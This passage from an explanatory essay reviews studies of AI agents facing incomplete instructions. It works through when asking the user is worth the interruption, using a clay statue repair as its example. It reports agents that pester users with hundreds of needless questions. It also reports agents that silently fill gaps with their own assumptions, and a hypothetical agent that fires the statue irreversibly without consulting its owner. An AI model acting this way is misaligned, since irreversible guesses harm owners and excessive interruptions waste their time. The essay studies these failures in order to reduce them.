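Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved in both respects with the strong prompt. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Deepseek, oddly, asked far less than before. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it repairs software about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 when it has the full reports. A model that can do the work evidently can't always notice that part of the instruction is missing.

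The agents also asked different kinds of questions. Claude Sonnet 4 first searched the software for what it could learn alone, then asked roughly four questions on average. When Qwen had to ask, it asked roughly six and obtained only slightly more information. Deepseek asked technical questions that users often couldn't answer. An agent may also fail to make good use of a good answer. Even after Qwen learned which files to change, it often searched for them again.

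Real users are probably less patient than the simulated one, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated user also had a complete report to consult. Experiments like this can measure whether an agent finds out a preference the user already has, but not whether its questions can help the user form one.

### Confident answers to another question

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is about agents that search for sources and write long reports. To find out what people leave out of their questions, Wen and colleagues had three junior researchers use one of these agents for two weeks, then compared the first and last versions of each unsuccessful question. Among the 176 questions that gained information, the first version lacked a limit such as a time, place or population in 45%, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Wen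 and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests.

On one of the tests, removing all three kinds of detail lowered the agents' scores by 60% to 65%. The scores measured how well each answer met the needs expressed in the original question. However, the cited sources supported the agents' claims about as often as before, so a reader who checked every reference would find little wrong. In one example, the original question asked about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, the answer was mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

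The next table shows how the agents reacted when all the important details were missing. The ranges cover the three tests.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and continued | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

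The agents' instructions didn't warn them that a question might be incomplete, so these figures describe what they do without encouragement. GPT-5.4 is considerably newer than the models in the software study and still asked for clarification less than a fifth of the time. Wen and colleagues also found that as the questions lost detail, the agents used fewer search terms from the question and more that appeared in neither the question nor anything they had read. This suggests that the agents filled the gaps with their own expectations.

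Stating an assumption warns the user without interrupting them, but in three of the four conditions, agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse, because agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, as Wen and colleagues suggest. These agents also went straight on to a finished report, so the user could object only afterwards. Correcting a report takes some time and money, but a statue's owner needs to read "I assume that the shape matters most" before the repair, because afterwards it may be too late to undo the damage.

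### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that asked about everything would be little use. A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let p be the probability that the agent's preferred reading is correct, L the loss if it acts on the wrong one, a the chance that the owner can answer, and c the cost of interrupting her. If her answers are reliable, the agent should ask when:

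a × (1 − p) × L > c

Suppose that ruining the statue is a loss of 100, interrupting the curator is a loss of 1, and the curator has an even chance of being able to answer. For the hearer who thought it 72% likely that "save the original" was about the clay, the left side is 0.5 × 0.28 × 100, or 14, so she should ask. The hearer from the exhibition thought it 76% likely that the message was about the shape. His result is 12, so he should ask too, even though the two would otherwise have ordered opposite repairs. For a choice of dusting cloth, where a mistake might be a loss of 2, the hearer who favours the clay gets only 0.28 and should pick a cloth without asking.

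The rule's weakness is that the agent has to supply p. An agent that is 99.9% sure of its reading gets 0.05 (0.5 × 0.001 × 100) and carries on, even though the statue is at stake. Most of the agents in Wen and colleagues' study behaved like this. The rule doesn't help an agent that sees only one reading.

Encouraging agents to ask questions reduces this problem but can make the interruptions intolerable. Suppose an owner gives 1,000 instructions, 100 of them incomplete, and the agents' error rates are the same as for software reports. With the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 would ask about 82 of the incomplete instructions and 27 of the others. Llama would ask about 94 of the incomplete instructions and 837 of the others, and the owner would soon stop reading its questions. Claude Sonnet 4 would still miss 18 incomplete instructions, which might include the one about the statue.

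The owner may also be unable to answer. Like Deepseek's technical questions, "What fraction of bronze would you accept?" asks for something she has probably never considered. She could more easily say whether she would mind the figure being bronze if visitors couldn't tell. Even then, the wording might influence her answer. Mentioning visitors makes the shape seem important, just as mentioning the laboratory would favour the clay. An agent could ask both questions, or ask what she would most regret losing, but this would interrupt her again.

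### The statue with all three remedies

Suppose the owner writes a fuller instruction: "Keep David safe. Preserve the shape first, then as much of the original clay as you can, and don't replace David with a copy." This rules out the sealed ball of clay and the bought replacement. It also allows bronze only where clay can't hold the shape.

Then a conservator offers to fire the figure in a kiln. This would harden the clay and probably stop the cracking, but it would change the clay permanently and might prevent the laboratory from dating it. The instruction doesn't settle whether fired clay is still the original clay, because the owner had never thought of firing it.

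A rule of interpretation can narrow the choice. If the agent reads the instruction narrowly, it might allow the firing, since nobody would be replacing any clay. If it reads the instruction by its purpose, the answer depends on why she wants the clay kept. Firing may be fine if she wants it kept because her grandmother shaped it, but if its age matters to her, firing could destroy the evidence of that age. Conservators generally prefer repairs that they can undo, and an agent following the same rule would support the figure with a frame for now. Such a rule is the kind of outside structure that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had in mind. The frame is probably the best choice for the next few weeks, but it won't do indefinitely if the cracks keep growing.

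So the agent has to ask, but it should first read the laboratory's letters in case the dating is already complete, just as Claude Sonnet 4 searched the software before asking anything. Then it can explain that firing would probably stop the cracks but might make the clay impossible to date, and ask whether she minds. She can answer without any view on what makes David the same statue. If she objects, the agent should record her reason along with her decision, because "I want to know how old it is" might help it judge a later proposal to soak the clay in resin, which "no firing" doesn't cover.

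This assumes that the agent notices there is something to ask. An agent that doesn't would send David to the kiln, reasoning that the shape comes first and that no clay will be lost. The owner can guard against this by adding "Ask me before you do anything to the clay that you can't undo" to the instructions. The agent then only has to recognize that a change is permanent, even if it misses the ambiguity.

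There is some evidence that written guidelines help a model ask clarifying questions. When Richter and colleagues added their guidelines to a model's instructions, the model used them as a checklist of what to ask the user. After ten turns of conversation, its accuracy was about 33 percentage points higher on the programming tasks and 14 points higher on the school mathematics. A checklist covers only the kinds of gap its author foresaw, but an item such as "anything you can't undo" covers many repairs that the owner has never heard of. It won't prompt a question about firing, though, if the agent doesn't know that firing is permanent.
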